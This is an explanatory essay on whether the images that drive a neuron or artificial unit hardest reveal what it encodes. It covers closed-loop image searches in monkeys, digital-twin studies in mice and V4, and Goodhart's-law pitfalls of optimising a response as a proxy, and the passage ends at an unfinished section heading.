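# Do the Images That Drive a Neuron Hardest Show What It Responds To?

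## What tuning peaks and invariances are and how they are found

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron in the visual brain by the images that make it fire most, and researchers who study artificial vision networks describe the elements of those networks the same way. But these images don't always make clear what the neuron responds to. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, give the example of a neuron that responds strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

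The neuron may respond to several unrelated things. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) show an artificial unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, and they suggest that single units may be the wrong thing to interpret. Alternatively, the three photographs may share a small local pattern that people miss because they see whole objects, which is the kind of explanation Wang and Ponce favour. Or the photographs may just be the best of a poor selection, and an image nobody showed might drive the neuron twice as hard.

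The method became famous through a 1950s experiment in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*). They found a cell that fired strongly to edges at a certain orientation. People call such a cell an edge detector, but that name implies more than the recording showed.

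### Tuning functions, peaks and level sets

A *unit* is a single neuron, a small cluster of neurons recorded together, or one element of an artificial network. Most of the recordings in Wang and Ponce's study came from clusters. A unit's response to an image is a single number, which is the activation of an artificial unit and usually the firing rate of a living one.

A unit's *tuning function* f gives its response f(I) to every image I. Nobody can measure all of it, because there are too many possible images. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* that a patch of only 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, allows about 10^3,010 different images. Every experiment therefore draws on a limited *image space*, such as a collection of photographs or all pixel arrays of some fixed contrast. Many neurons fire more whenever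 contrast goes up, as DiMattina and Zhang (2013) note in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, so a search without a contrast limit might find little more than the same picture at higher contrast.

A third kind of image space comes from a *generator*, a trained network G that turns a list of numbers z, the latent code, into an image G(z). The experimenter changes z and records f(G(z)). One widely used generator takes codes of 4,096 numbers, which is still a lot, but small changes to the code produce small, coherent changes in the image, unlike changing pixels one at a time.

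A *peak image* is an image at which f is highest, either among its neighbours (a local peak) or in the whole image space (a global peak). The global peak is I* = arg max f(I), with I ranging over the image space, so I* may change if the space does, even for the same unit. A peak can also include more than one image. DiMattina and Zhang describe a unit that is sensitive to one property of the stimulus but not to another, so its best stimuli form a ridge.

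A *level set* contains all the images in the space that evoke the same response c:

{I : f(I) = c}, or, with a generator, {G(z) : f(G(z)) = c}.

A level set joins images that evoke the same response, just as a contour line on a map joins places of equal height. An *invariance* is a change to an image that leaves the response the same, and so moves along a level set. Wang and Ponce (2022) use this broad definition in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*.

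A made-up unit shows how the terms fit together. Let its images be edges that differ in angle θ and position p, and let its response be

f(θ, p) = 100 · exp(−(θ − 90)² / 800).

Position does not appear on the right-hand side, so the response reaches 100 for a vertical edge at any position, and the peak is a ridge. The response falls to about 61 at both 70 and 110 degrees, so the level set for 61 consists of two lines, one for each angle, along which only position varies. Sliding an edge sideways is an invariance in the everyday sense. Swapping an edge at 70 degrees for one at 110 degrees also leaves the response unchanged, so it counts as an invariance by the definition, though few people would say that the unit ignores orientation.

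The image space in this example has two dimensions and the level set has one. In a space of d dimensions, a level set ordinarily has d − 1, because the equation f = c removes one degree of freedom. (At the exact height of a peak, the level set can shrink to separate points.) With codes of 4,096 numbers, the images that evoke the same response therefore span 4,095 dimensions. No experiment can list them all, so a reported invariance rests on a sample of a few directions out of very many.

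The recordings in this field come mostly from macaque monkeys and from three stages of the pathway for recognising objects. V1, the primary visual cortex, is an early stage, where neurons respond to edges of particular orientations and to coarser or finer patterns. In V4, a middle stage, Lad, Franke and colleagues needed combinations of form, colour and texture to describe what drives and suppresses single neurons (*Letting the neural code speak*, 2026). PIT, the posterior inferotemporal cortex, is a later stage. Ponce and colleagues recorded one neuron there that responded best to the faces and torsos of monkeys, out of 2,550 natural images.

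### Three ways of finding a peak

The oldest and simplest method is to show the unit every photograph in a collection, rank them by response and look at the top of the list. With a living animal the collection has to be small, typically a few thousand images at most. Lad and colleagues avoided this limit by using digital twins, networks trained to predict the responses of recorded neurons. They ran 1.2 million photographs through each neuron's twin and kept the 15 with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest.

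Nguyen and colleagues list several drawbacks of ranking images. It takes a great many tests, and the collection may not contain the most informative images. A photograph also contains many things, so if the top-ranked image shows a bird on a branch, the unit may respond to the bird or to the branch. It is also hard to summarize many top-ranked images in one description, a criticism that *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) repeats. Olah and colleagues, however, point out that ranking turns up varied examples and shows weak responses as well as strong ones.

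The alternative is to make the image instead of looking for it, which goes by the name of *activation maximisation*. In an artificial network this is easy to set up, because the researcher knows every connection and can calculate, for each pixel, how much the unit's response would change if that pixel changed slightly. Those numbers together are the gradient. The search starts from random noise and takes small steps along it:

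I_next = I_now + ε · ∂f/∂I,

where ε is the size of the step. It is much the same calculation that trains a network, except that the connections stay frozen and the image changes. The result is called a feature visualization.

Without constraints, the search fails because it ends on high-frequency speckle that resembles nothing yet drives the unit very hard. (These images are the main evidence cited by people who apply Goodhart's law here, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once it is optimised.) Researchers therefore constrain the search. Some subtract a penalty for roughness and maximise f(I) − R(I). Some blur the image at each step, or shift and rotate it at random so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Others search the latent codes of a generator, following the gradient of f(G(z)) with respect to z. These methods produce much better images, but *A Distributional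 View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that hand-made constraints may introduce their own biases, and Olah and colleagues concede that with a learned generator it may be unclear what came from the unit and what from the generator.

The local maximum that a gradient search reaches also depends on where it starts. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports five restarts of such a search on a model of human brain responses, with a face-selective region as the target. The runs kept producing face-like images, but the clearest face did not come from the run with the highest activation.

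Nobody can calculate a gradient through a living brain, because its connections are unknown, so experimenters use *closed-loop search*, which doesn't need one. In Wang and Ponce's 2026 study, the experimenters first pick a unit and find its receptive field, the part of the visual scene where images affect it. A generator then turns 30 starting codes into a first batch of pictures. The monkey keeps its eyes on a small dot while each picture appears for 100 milliseconds, followed by 150 milliseconds of blank screen. Each picture's score is the unit's mean firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after the picture appears. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES uses the scores to shift and reshape the distribution it samples from towards codes that scored well, and produces a new batch of codes for the generator. The cycle repeats for 10 to 60 rounds, until the responses level off.

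Ponce and colleagues had used a simpler genetic algorithm. Each generation contained 40 images. The ten best codes passed unchanged into the next generation, and mutation and recombination produced the other 30. A session ran for up to 250 generations over one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey was willing to keep looking. Adaptive search of this kind predates generators. DiMattina and Zhang trace it to work on the frog's visual system, and describe later studies that evolved outlines for V4 neurons and solid shapes for neurons further along the visual pathway.

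A search can find images that activate a unit more strongly than the top-ranked photograph in a large collection. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, ran the closed loop on an artificial unit trained to recognise goldfish, without giving the algorithm access to the network's connections. The highest activation was 30.67 among 10,000 random photographs and 40.55, for a picture of a goldfish, among all 1.4 million photographs in the collection. The search reached 72.42 using 10,000 images.

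This large gap is evidence against treating the top photograph as the unit's peak. It doesn't show that 72.42 is the maximum, because a search that has levelled off may have reached only a local peak. DiMattina and Zhang point out that without prior knowledge of the neuron, no experiment can prove that a peak is global. Ponce and colleagues say they do not know whether they found global peaks, or whether a neuron should have a single best image. When they repeated the search on one neuron on different days, the final images were similar but not identical. The generator also limits which images a search can find, since DeePSim tends to produce textures and BigGAN whole objects, and neither can produce every image.

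Experimenters can also aim the loop at a level set. In *The iso-response method* (2012) the goal is to hold the response constant: the experimenter chooses a target, say a certain number of spikes, and adjusts two components of the stimulus until the neuron gives it, then repeats this along other directions to trace the contour. For artificial units, Wang and Ponce's 2022 paper does something similar with a generator. It looks for codes z that make

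|f(G(z)) − c| + β · D(G(z), I*)

as small as possible, where D measures how different an image looks from the peak image I*. A positive β finds images that resemble the peak and still evoke the response c. A negative β finds images as unlike it as possible.

### Four things "the unit responds to X" can mean

Suppose a closed-loop search on the centipede neuron levels off at a row of evenly spaced dark bars, and that something like it turns up in the centipede's legs, the truck's grille and the bridge's girders. The experimenter writes that the neuron responds to rows of bars. That sentence can make four different claims:

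- Drive: an image with a row of bars makes the neuron fire hard.
- Cause: when the neuron fires in ordinary scenes, it fires because of a row of bars.
- Summary: likeness to a row of bars accounts for the whole tuning function, weak responses included.
- Readout: later stages of the brain use the neuron's activity as a sign that a row of bars is there.

A peak image directly supports the drive claim and no other. The experimenter showed the picture and the neuron fired.

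Testing the claim about cause requires a different experiment, such as erasing only the bars from the centipede photograph. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation already helps here, because it separates what causes a response from what accompanies the cause. They have a point, since birds in photographs often come with branches, whereas a search that starts from noise should add a branch only if the branch raises the response. But what raises the response most in a synthetic image may be rare outside the laboratory. The neuron's everyday firing could be mostly moderate responses to something common, which a search for the maximum would miss.

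A neuron's peak may be a poor summary of its tuning, because very different tuning functions can share a peak. Imagine three units that all respond most to a vertical edge. The first loses half its response when the edge tilts by 10 degrees, and the second only when it tilts by 60. The third is tuned as narrowly as the first but also responds at half strength to faces. A search for the best image could return the same picture for all three. DiMattina and Zhang warn that the best stimulus may reveal little about a neuron's function if nobody has explored its responses to other stimuli. Xiao and Kreiman, who built a tool for finding best images, agree that even a diverse set of them does not fully characterise a neuron.

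The readout claim is about how later areas use a neuron's output, not about f. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025) describes both the usual view of a neuron as a tuning curve and a second view, in which a later area weights and sums the activity of many differently tuned neurons. In the simplest case, the later area computes w₁f₁(I) + w₂f₂(I) + …. Two neurons with identical tuning functions can have weights of opposite sign, in which case the same burst of firing counts for a conclusion when it comes from one neuron and against it when it comes from the other. The subtitle of Lehky and Sejnowski's *Network model of shape-from-shading* (1988) is "neural function arises from both receptive and projective fields". A projective field is the set of units that a given unit feeds, and showing pictures and recording the unit's own response does not reveal it.

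Researchers disagree about how much a tuning peak shows beyond which images drive a neuron. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021) treats images evolved in a closed loop as visualizations of the information that a site in the cortex encodes. Lad and colleagues, by contrast, hold that finding the images that drive a neuron does not reveal which visual features it encodes.

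## The case that the strongest stimulus shows what a unit detects

On this view, a visual neuron is a detector, and the way to learn what it detects is to find what makes it fire hardest. The standard example is Hubel and Wiesel's cat cell, which *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* describes as firing strongly for a bar of light only at certain positions and orientations. The cell's selectivity matters as much as the strength of its response, because a cell that fired for nearly everything would also have a best stimulus, but nobody would call it a detector.

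### Trigger features and critical features

The physiologist Horace Barlow turned findings of this kind into a theory. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), he proposed five "dogmas" about how the firing of single neurons relates to what a person experiences. The second is that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. The third concerns *trigger features*, the stimuli that make a sensory neuron fire. Barlow proposed that experience and development match these features to redundant patterns, in which one part predicts the rest. An edge is redundant because a short piece of it predicts where the next piece will be. The fifth dogma is that a high firing rate corresponds to high certainty that the trigger feature is present.

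If these dogmas are right, it makes sense to look for the best stimulus. If few neurons are active at any moment, a given neuron will be quiet for most images, and the rare image that makes it fire hard is the informative one. If a higher rate also means more certainty, the image with the highest rate is the clearest example of the feature. Both premises could be false, though, and the argument would not apply to a neuron whose moderate responses carry much of its information.

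By the late 1970s, "feature detector" was the usual name for such a neuron. Mollon's *The Feature Detector* (1977) described neurons apparently designed to detect features that matter to the animal's survival or help it identify objects. Describing the neurons as "designed" includes the readout claim, since a detector is supposed to have a purpose.

Bars and edges are easy to think of, but nobody had a short list of likely features for neurons further along the pathway, so the neuroscientist Keiji Tanaka worked backwards from whole objects. The experimenter shows a neuron many objects and keeps the one that evokes the strongest response. The experimenter then simplifies the picture one step at a time, for example by removing the colour, then the texture, then part of the outline, and restores any detail whose removal weakens the response. The simplest picture that still evokes the full response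 shows the neuron's *critical feature*. The idea is still in use, for example in Wang and Ponce's discussion of the centipede neuron.

Each step of Tanaka's method tests what causes the neuron to respond, which ranking photographs does not do. But the experimenter starts with whatever object is at hand and tests only the changes they think of. Two people who start from different objects could find different critical features for the same neuron. The starting object may not be close to a peak in the neuron's response, either. Ponce and colleagues note that when researchers systematically deformed an effective stimulus, neurons often responded better to the deformed version than to the original.

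### Taking the choice of images away from the experimenter

Xiao and Kreiman describe the traditional way of finding effective stimuli as a mixture of intuition, earlier findings and luck. The experimenter's choice of stimuli can limit what the experiment reveals. Ponce and colleagues give the example of a neuron that prefers faces but is tested with curves. It may well respond more to tighter curves, but curvature alone would not explain its selectivity.

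Closed-loop search seemed to remove the problem, because the experimenter sets the rules and the recorded responses determine which images come next. It also offers a check on older work, since if a generated image drives a neuron harder than the best member of a hand-made family of shapes, that family left out something the neuron responds to. The long-term hope is a complete catalogue of such patterns, or a "visual alphabet," a phrase reported in TheScienceBreaker's *How machine intelligence helps in translating the neural code*. Margaret Livingstone, the senior author of the 2019 study by Ponce and colleagues, called the method "a totally unbiased way of asking the cell what it really wants" in Neuroscience News' *These trippy images were designed by AI to super-stimulate monkey neurons*.

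That study ran 46 searches in six monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, the late part of the pathway, which includes PIT. Each search began from 40 grey textures. Between the generated images, the monkeys saw reference images, including faces, body parts, places and line drawings. The reference images stayed the same, so the neuron's responses to them showed whether it was simply becoming more or less excitable during the session.

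In 45 of the 46 searches, the response to the generated images changed significantly, with average gains of 25 to 84 spikes per second, depending on the animal. Over the same sessions, the average change for the reference images ranged from a loss of 11 to a gain of 9 spikes per second. The maximum responses favored generated images less consistently than the usual summary suggests. Maximum responses to generated and natural images differed significantly in 25 of the 46 experiments, and the generated image produced the higher response in 24 of those. In the other 21, the difference was not significant.

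In a few experiments, natural images evoked a stronger response than the images produced by the search. One site responded slightly more, by four spikes per second, to photographs of an animal-care worker in a protective mask and gown, whom the monkeys saw every day. The search had started from textures and produced an image resembling this person, which is rather good evidence for the method. Results at other sites were less recognisable. At one, the search repeatedly produced a black dot on a tan background, just left of where the monkey was looking, and Ponce and colleagues suggest that this site may be like neurons known to respond best to a single eye. At another, which responded more to photographs of places, the search produced straight-edged, boxy shapes.

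The search also recovered oriented edges in V1, where researchers agree that they matter. In a seventh monkey, the team ran six searches on V1 sites and separately measured the sites' preferred orientations with striped patterns. The orientations in the part of the evolved image that fell on the receptive field matched the measured preferences with an average correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data.

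Livingstone's "totally unbiased" is still too strong, because although the method frees the experimenter from picking candidate images by hand, someone still has to choose the generator. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* explains that the generator was trained on more than a million photographs to turn activity in one layer of an image-recognition network back into pictures. Some of the evolved images contained the same blob to the right of centre. Ponce and colleagues recognised it as a fault of the generator because it kept appearing in the same place, including in simulated searches with no neuron involved. A less obvious flaw would be harder to detect.

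### The same argument for artificial networks

Researchers can sometimes work out in advance what an artificial unit should respond to. In a network's first layer, the image that drives a unit hardest can be calculated directly from the connection weights, and the search used by Ponce and colleagues found images that resembled it. In the last layer, each unit is trained to respond to a particular category. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* reports searches on such units in four networks. The searches produced red and black spots for ladybird units, orange and black wings for monarch butterfly units, and yellow-green clusters for pineapple units.

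The units in between have no label, so researchers have to infer one from the peak image. *Feature Visualization* illustrates how this works and how it can go wrong. For one unit in the network GoogLeNet, an ordinary search produced eyes and downward-curving edges, which looked like the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then made several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but they all had a furry texture. Photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with it detecting this texture, including one of a spoon similar in colour and texture to dog fur.

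So the single best image suggested the wrong feature, or at least too narrow a one, and correcting this took more images and a look at photographs. Olah and colleagues acknowledge such limits, including that their diversity term can itself introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes. They also explain that weak constraints on the search avoid misleading correlations but produce images with less connection to real use, while strong constraints produce realistic images but may bring the misleading correlations back. They conclude that feature visualization "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" by itself. Their position is more modest than the pure detector view, because they treat the peak image as a hypothesis about the unit and then test it.

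### Digital twins and the return to the animal

A closed-loop search takes much of a recording session for each neuron. With digital twins, which are models trained on neurons' responses to thousands of photographs, experimenters can run the search for hundreds of neurons at once, without the animal. The search can follow the model's gradient, as with any artificial unit. Andreas Tolias, who helped develop the approach, says in an announcement from Baylor College of Medicine that such a model allows "essentially unlimited experiments".

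But the search finds the image that drives the twin hardest, which may not be the one that drives the neuron hardest. The twin learned from photographs, and the search can easily reach images for which it predicts poorly. Measuring the real neuron's response to the image is therefore the important check.

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most*, built this check into the experiment. On the first day they showed five mice 5,000 different greyscale photographs, each for half a second, and recorded the activity of over 2,000 V1 neurons per mouse by fluorescence microscopy. They showed another 100 photographs ten times each to measure how reliable the responses were. Overnight they trained the twins, which also took account of eye position, pupil size and running. The twins reached 77.8 percent of the accuracy that the neurons' own variability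 allows. The team then computed peak images for 150 neurons per mouse and showed them to the same neurons over the following days, with brightness and contrast matched to the other test images.

The peak images contained sharp corners, checkerboards, irregular dots and curved strokes, rather than the Gabor patches that textbooks would lead one to expect. Gabor patches are small sets of blurred stripes that fade at the edges. Searches from different random starting images gave much the same result for a given neuron. The neurons' responses to these images correlated fairly well with the twins' predictions (0.68 on average).

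Walker and colleagues compared each neuron's peak image with four other images. The first was the neuron's linear filter, which is the best image for a neuron that only adds up pixel brightnesses with fixed weights. The second was the Gabor patch for which the twin predicted the strongest response. The third was the best of 5,000 new photographs, cropped to the size and position of the peak image, and the fourth was the same photograph uncropped.

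| Rival image | Neurons tested | Responded more to the peak image | Significantly more to the peak image | Significantly more to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear filter | 750 (five mice) | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 (one mouse) | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped | 150 (one mouse) | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Same photograph, uncropped | 150 (one mouse) | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The peak images evoked stronger responses than the alternatives in every comparison, but only about a third of the neurons responded significantly more to their peak image than to the best cropped photograph. Walker and colleagues also chose only neurons that both a linear model and the full network predicted reasonably well, and from these took the 150 per mouse for which the network most outperformed the linear model. These neurons are the least likely to behave like classical edge detectors, so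 the peak images' large advantage over Gabor patches may not hold for mouse V1 as a whole.

A later mouse study, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), used a stricter control to test whether resembling a neuron's peak image is enough for a picture to drive it well. The researchers used twins to make images that should keep the response high while looking different from the peak image. As controls, they altered the peak image in random directions, keeping every control closer to it, pixel by pixel, than the twins' images were. The controls evoked only 55 percent as much activity as the twins' images. The twins had evidently captured which changes to the image matter to the neuron's response and which do not.

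Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo made the same kind of test in monkeys, in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019). They mapped between five and 40 V4 neurons at a time onto a network trained to recognise objects. MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* reports that the resulting images raised the target neurons' activity, on average, about 40 percent above its level for natural images. The team also tried the harder task of driving one neuron strongly while keeping its neighbours quiet. For most of the neurons they tried, the target's activity rose with little increase in its neighbours.

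The baseline was less demanding than in the mouse experiment, where Walker and colleagues had searched thousands of photographs for the one that drove each neuron hardest. The "natural" images here were computer renderings of objects, pasted at random positions and sizes onto unrelated photographs, as Ren and Bashivan (2024) describe in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*

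The V4 models were also much worse at predicting responses to the images they had generated, with about 54 percent accuracy, compared with nearly 90 percent for natural images. Ren and Bashivan reanalyzed the recordings site by site. A standard network predicted responses to naturalistic images well, which they defined as a correlation above 0.6, at 85 percent of sites. For synthetic images, it did so at only 38 percent of sites, and the correlation was below 0.4 at another 40 percent. When they fitted the model to the synthetic images instead, it predicted responses to those better but could barely predict responses to the naturalistic ones.

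Models this inaccurate can still produce such effective images because the search only requires them to predict which changes to a picture will make a neuron fire more. A twin can get this right even when it is badly wrong about how much the neuron will fire. Its success in finding a strong stimulus is therefore a poor reason to trust its other predictions about synthetic images.

### Does the peak belong to the neuron or to the model?

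Some researchers are content to describe the model. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* (2026) computes the images that its model predicts will most strongly drive voxels, small blocks of tissue in a brain scan. It doesn't require the images to look natural, because that constraint might make them less faithful to the model. This is reasonable for studying the model, but it leaves open how closely these images match the ones that would drive the brain hardest.

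The problem is clearest in a recent study of V4, Willeke and colleagues' *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*. They recorded more than 1,200 single neurons in two monkeys with probes that pass down through the cortex, and built the twins on ResNet-50, a network already trained to classify photographs. They used the recordings to fit only the last step, which maps the network's features to each neuron's response. The peak images showed fur-like textures, grids, curves and patterns that look like eyes.

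The team tested 55 of these neurons in one monkey. For each neuron, they compared the peak image with the seven photograph crops, out of 5,000, for which the twin predicted the strongest responses, matched in size, position and contrast. The crops looked a lot like the peak image, but the peak image drove the neurons harder on average. The twins predicted responses to this mix of generated images and crops as well as they predicted responses to full photographs, so the accuracy problem in the earlier V4 work did not recur. These were favourable cases, because the team had chosen the best-predicted neurons from each recording.

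Willeke and colleagues found that neurons on the same probe tended to have similar peak images, which suggested to them that V4 groups neurons by the features they prefer. When human observers compared nine peak images from one recording session with nine from other sessions, they picked the single-session set as more consistent in 73 percent of cases. The peak images also fell into 17 clusters, several of which resembled known types of unit in artificial networks. The team saw this resemblance as a sign that brains and artificial networks may share strategies for encoding images.

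The journal eLife published the preprint with its reviews. According to the eLife assessment, the evidence is generally solid, but several key claims need further controls, especially on why neurons resemble one another and how much the results depend on modelling choices. One reviewer points out that the team used only one network, ResNet-50, so the peak images could reflect its architecture and training photographs. Both reviewers see a risk of circularity in the comparison with artificial networks. Peak images built entirely from an artificial network's features would be likely to resemble the features of artificial networks.

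The recordings resolve part of this. The patterns drove V4 neurons harder than well-matched photographs did, which there would be no reason to expect if they came purely from ResNet-50. But a high firing rate confirms only that an image is effective. Many different images may drive a neuron about equally hard, and the network's biases could determine which of them the search returns. For the same neuron, a twin built on another network might produce an equally effective image with no eye in it. The animal's response could not be used to distinguish the two images, and the clusters depend on this kind of difference.

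The direct remedy is to build twins of the same neurons from several different kinds of network and see which details recur. Walker and colleagues averaged over four copies of their network, but the copies differed only in their random starting weights. Ren and Bashivan's results suggest that the choice of network matters. Of the 38 networks they compared, those trained to resist small deceptive changes to an image often generalized considerably better to synthetic images. The ResNet-50 in the V4 study was trained this way, which made it a sensible choice, but the study's twins were built from that network alone.

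### Drive, cause, summary and readout

The claim that these images strongly drive their intended neurons is secure. When researchers showed the images to the animals, those neurons fired more than they did for strong rival images. The effect was also specific to each neuron. Walker and colleagues showed each neuron the peak images of all 150 neurons chosen in that mouse, and the neurons consistently responded more to their own.

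The evidence partly supports the cause claim. In the mouse experiment, the best photograph patches often looked strikingly like the peak images, so the patterns do occur in ordinary scenes. But strong responses to them are rare. By the twins' predictions, only 1.6 percent of photograph patches would drive a neuron above half of its peak level, and only 0.04 percent above three quarters. This may fit Barlow's view, since a detector should be quiet most of the time. It also means that nearly all of a neuron's everyday activity lies in the lower half of its range, yet none of these experiments removed the supposed feature from ordinary photographs to see whether the weaker responses went away.

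The evidence on the summary claim is mixed. Ponce and colleagues argued that if an evolved image reveals a neuron's tuning, it should predict responses to new photographs. They measured likeness by activity in one layer of an artificial network, and picked the ten photographs most like the evolved image, ten of middling likeness and the ten least like it. Across three monkeys, the typical response fell by between 6 and 21 spikes per second with each step away. The evolved image therefore did predict responses to new photographs, but only coarsely, since the test sorted them into just three groups. Walker and colleagues used each peak image as a template and scored pictures by how well they matched it, pixel by pixel. These scores followed the neurons' responses less closely than scores from the linear filter did, even though the linear filter is the weaker stimulus. The image that drives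 a neuron hardest can therefore be a worse guide to its other responses than an image that drives it less.

These experiments tell us almost nothing about readout, because they measured the firing of the target neurons and not how later areas used it. But if an image can drive one V4 neuron while its neighbours stay quiet, an experimenter could use that image to look for a change in a later area, or in what the monkey reports seeing.

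## The case that a high response is a proxy that optimisation can break

Inferring a feature from a peak image treats the unit's response as a measure of how much of that feature an image contains. A search for the maximum ends at the images that score highest on this measure, and the measure may be least accurate for those images, even if it works well for ordinary ones.

The general version of this worry comes from economics. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the effect in terms of a goal G that someone cares about but can't observe, and a proxy M that they can. In the simplest case, the person keeps only the options for which M reaches some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when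 optimising for M destroys the statistical relationship between M and G.

They distinguish four variants, which Garrabrant's earlier *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates with height as a proxy for skill at basketball. In the regressional variant, selecting for a high proxy also selects for whatever else raises it, so a random seven-footer is probably not as good as the best player, who may be much shorter. In the extremal variant, the relationship between the proxy and the goal breaks down at extreme values. The tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. In the causal variant, someone acts on the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, or mistakes which causes which, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. The adversarial variant involves other people with their own aims, such as players who lie about their height.

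Neither work discusses neurons, so applying the scheme to peak images means deciding what the goal is. If a researcher only wants an image that drives the unit hard, the response is the goal and, apart from measurement noise, there is no proxy. This criticism therefore barely affects the drive claim. Goodhart's law matters when the goal is something else, such as finding the feature that makes the unit fire in ordinary scenes.

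### Selection on noise

Suppose 1,000 images all drive a neuron at a true rate of 20 spikes per second, and each trial adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. If the experimenter shows each image once, the highest response will average about 36, because the largest of 1,000 normal draws lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The image that produced it will seem to drive the neuron 80 percent harder than the average image does, but its response will average 20 when the experimenter shows it again.

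Real images differ, so suppose the true rates also vary, again with a standard deviation of 5. The highest single response now averages about 43. On average, half of its excess over 20 is noise, so the image that produced it has a true rate of about 31, while the best image in the set has a true rate of about 36. Choosing the image with the highest response therefore finds a good image, but overestimates its true rate and probably misses the best one.

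When this is the only problem, *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends still choosing the option with the highest proxy value, then using a second measurement with independent error to find out how good it is. For a neuron, the second measurement is a new set of trials. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this problem the easiest variant to overcome, since Bayes' rule gives the right discount if the size of the noise is known. Here the discount is half the excess.

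The trials used to select the winning image can't also be used to measure how strongly the neuron responds to it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this error circular analysis, or "double dipping". In its example, a manipulation leaves the average firing rate of a population unchanged, but the researchers sort the neurons by their activity before the manipulation. The neurons that started low then seem to have increased, because many of them were low partly by chance and would have risen anyway.

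Wang and Ponce had to deal with this problem in their closed-loop searches because they showed each image only once. They therefore counted a search as successful if the responses in two consecutive blocks of 25 to 40 images exceeded those in the first two blocks. Averaging 30 responses would reduce the noise in the example from 5 spikes per second to about 0.9. A little selection remains, since a session could run to 60 blocks and any consecutive pair could count as the success. When they later measured tuning around the end of a search, they showed each image five to seven times.

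The damage noise does depends on its distribution as well as its size. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. If the error is normally distributed, the effect is weak. If very large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), higher proxy values among the top scores go with lower goal values.

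Recording equipment could cause a crude version of this. If an electrode produced a spurious burst of 200 spikes per second on one trial in 500, then 1,000 single trials would have an 86 percent chance of including at least one such burst. The winning image would be whatever was on the screen at the time. Someone would have to repeat the trial to expose the mistake.

Artificial units usually give the same response to the same image, so they have no trial noise. But Manheim and Garrabrant's point is broader, because it covers anything besides the goal that raises the proxy. If a unit responds mostly to fur but also slightly to redness, its peak image will tend to show red fur, and repeating the measurement won't change that. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional errors are unavoidable with an imperfect proxy, and that Goodhart's law is about things going unexpectedly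 wrong. That seems fair for trial noise, which physiologists already expect. It is less convincing for the red fur, because someone looking at the image can't tell which feature the unit only slightly prefers.

### Leaving the range of ordinary images

*Embedded Agency* relates the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply outside the observed range.

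Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. Someone may fit a model that is too simple, such as a low-degree polynomial, in a region where the missing terms are too small to notice. Optimisation then leads to a region where those terms are large. Or the relationship itself may change, as when the wind is too strong for an instrument and it starts to read too low.

A digital twin is exposed to the first problem because it learns from photographs and the search then moves to images unlike them. This would naturally explain why Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo's V4 models predicted responses so poorly for the images generated with them. Running the twin again would repeat its error, so the images have to be retested on the neuron itself.

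The second problem can arise even when the researcher has access to the unit itself. Xiao and Kreiman's search, for example, drove their goldfish unit far beyond its response to any photograph in the collection. A researcher could check whether photographs with higher activations contain more goldfish, but the check can't cover activations as high as the peak image's.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, report that searches on standard image-recognition networks usually produce much higher activations than photographs do. In a network trained to resist small deceptive changes to an image, the activations from searches and photographs were closer, and for some units a photograph produced a slightly higher activation than the search did. In Ponce and colleagues' monkey recordings, too, the generated images often did not produce clearly stronger responses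 than natural ones. Many of the generated images still looked nothing like photographs, so a similar response does not mean that the images are similar.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an example in which a proxy and a goal are normally distributed and correlated, but only points within a certain distance of the centre are allowed. Suppose each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the limit is a distance of 6. Among 1,000 random points, the one with the highest proxy value will score about 3.2 on the proxy and about 2.6 on the goal. With enough points, the correlation stops mattering and the boundary determines which point has the highest proxy value. That point approaches a proxy value of 6 and a goal value of 0, where the allowed disc extends furthest in the proxy's direction.

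Image searches also have limits, such as a cap on contrast or the range of images a generator can produce. When contrast is capped, a search will use it for whatever raises the response and drop features that merely accompany those causes in photographs. Olah and colleagues would welcome this, because they optimise images to separate causes from the features that accompany them. It is a problem only for someone who wants to know how the unit behaves in scenes where those accompanying features are present.

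### Causes, accompaniments and manipulation

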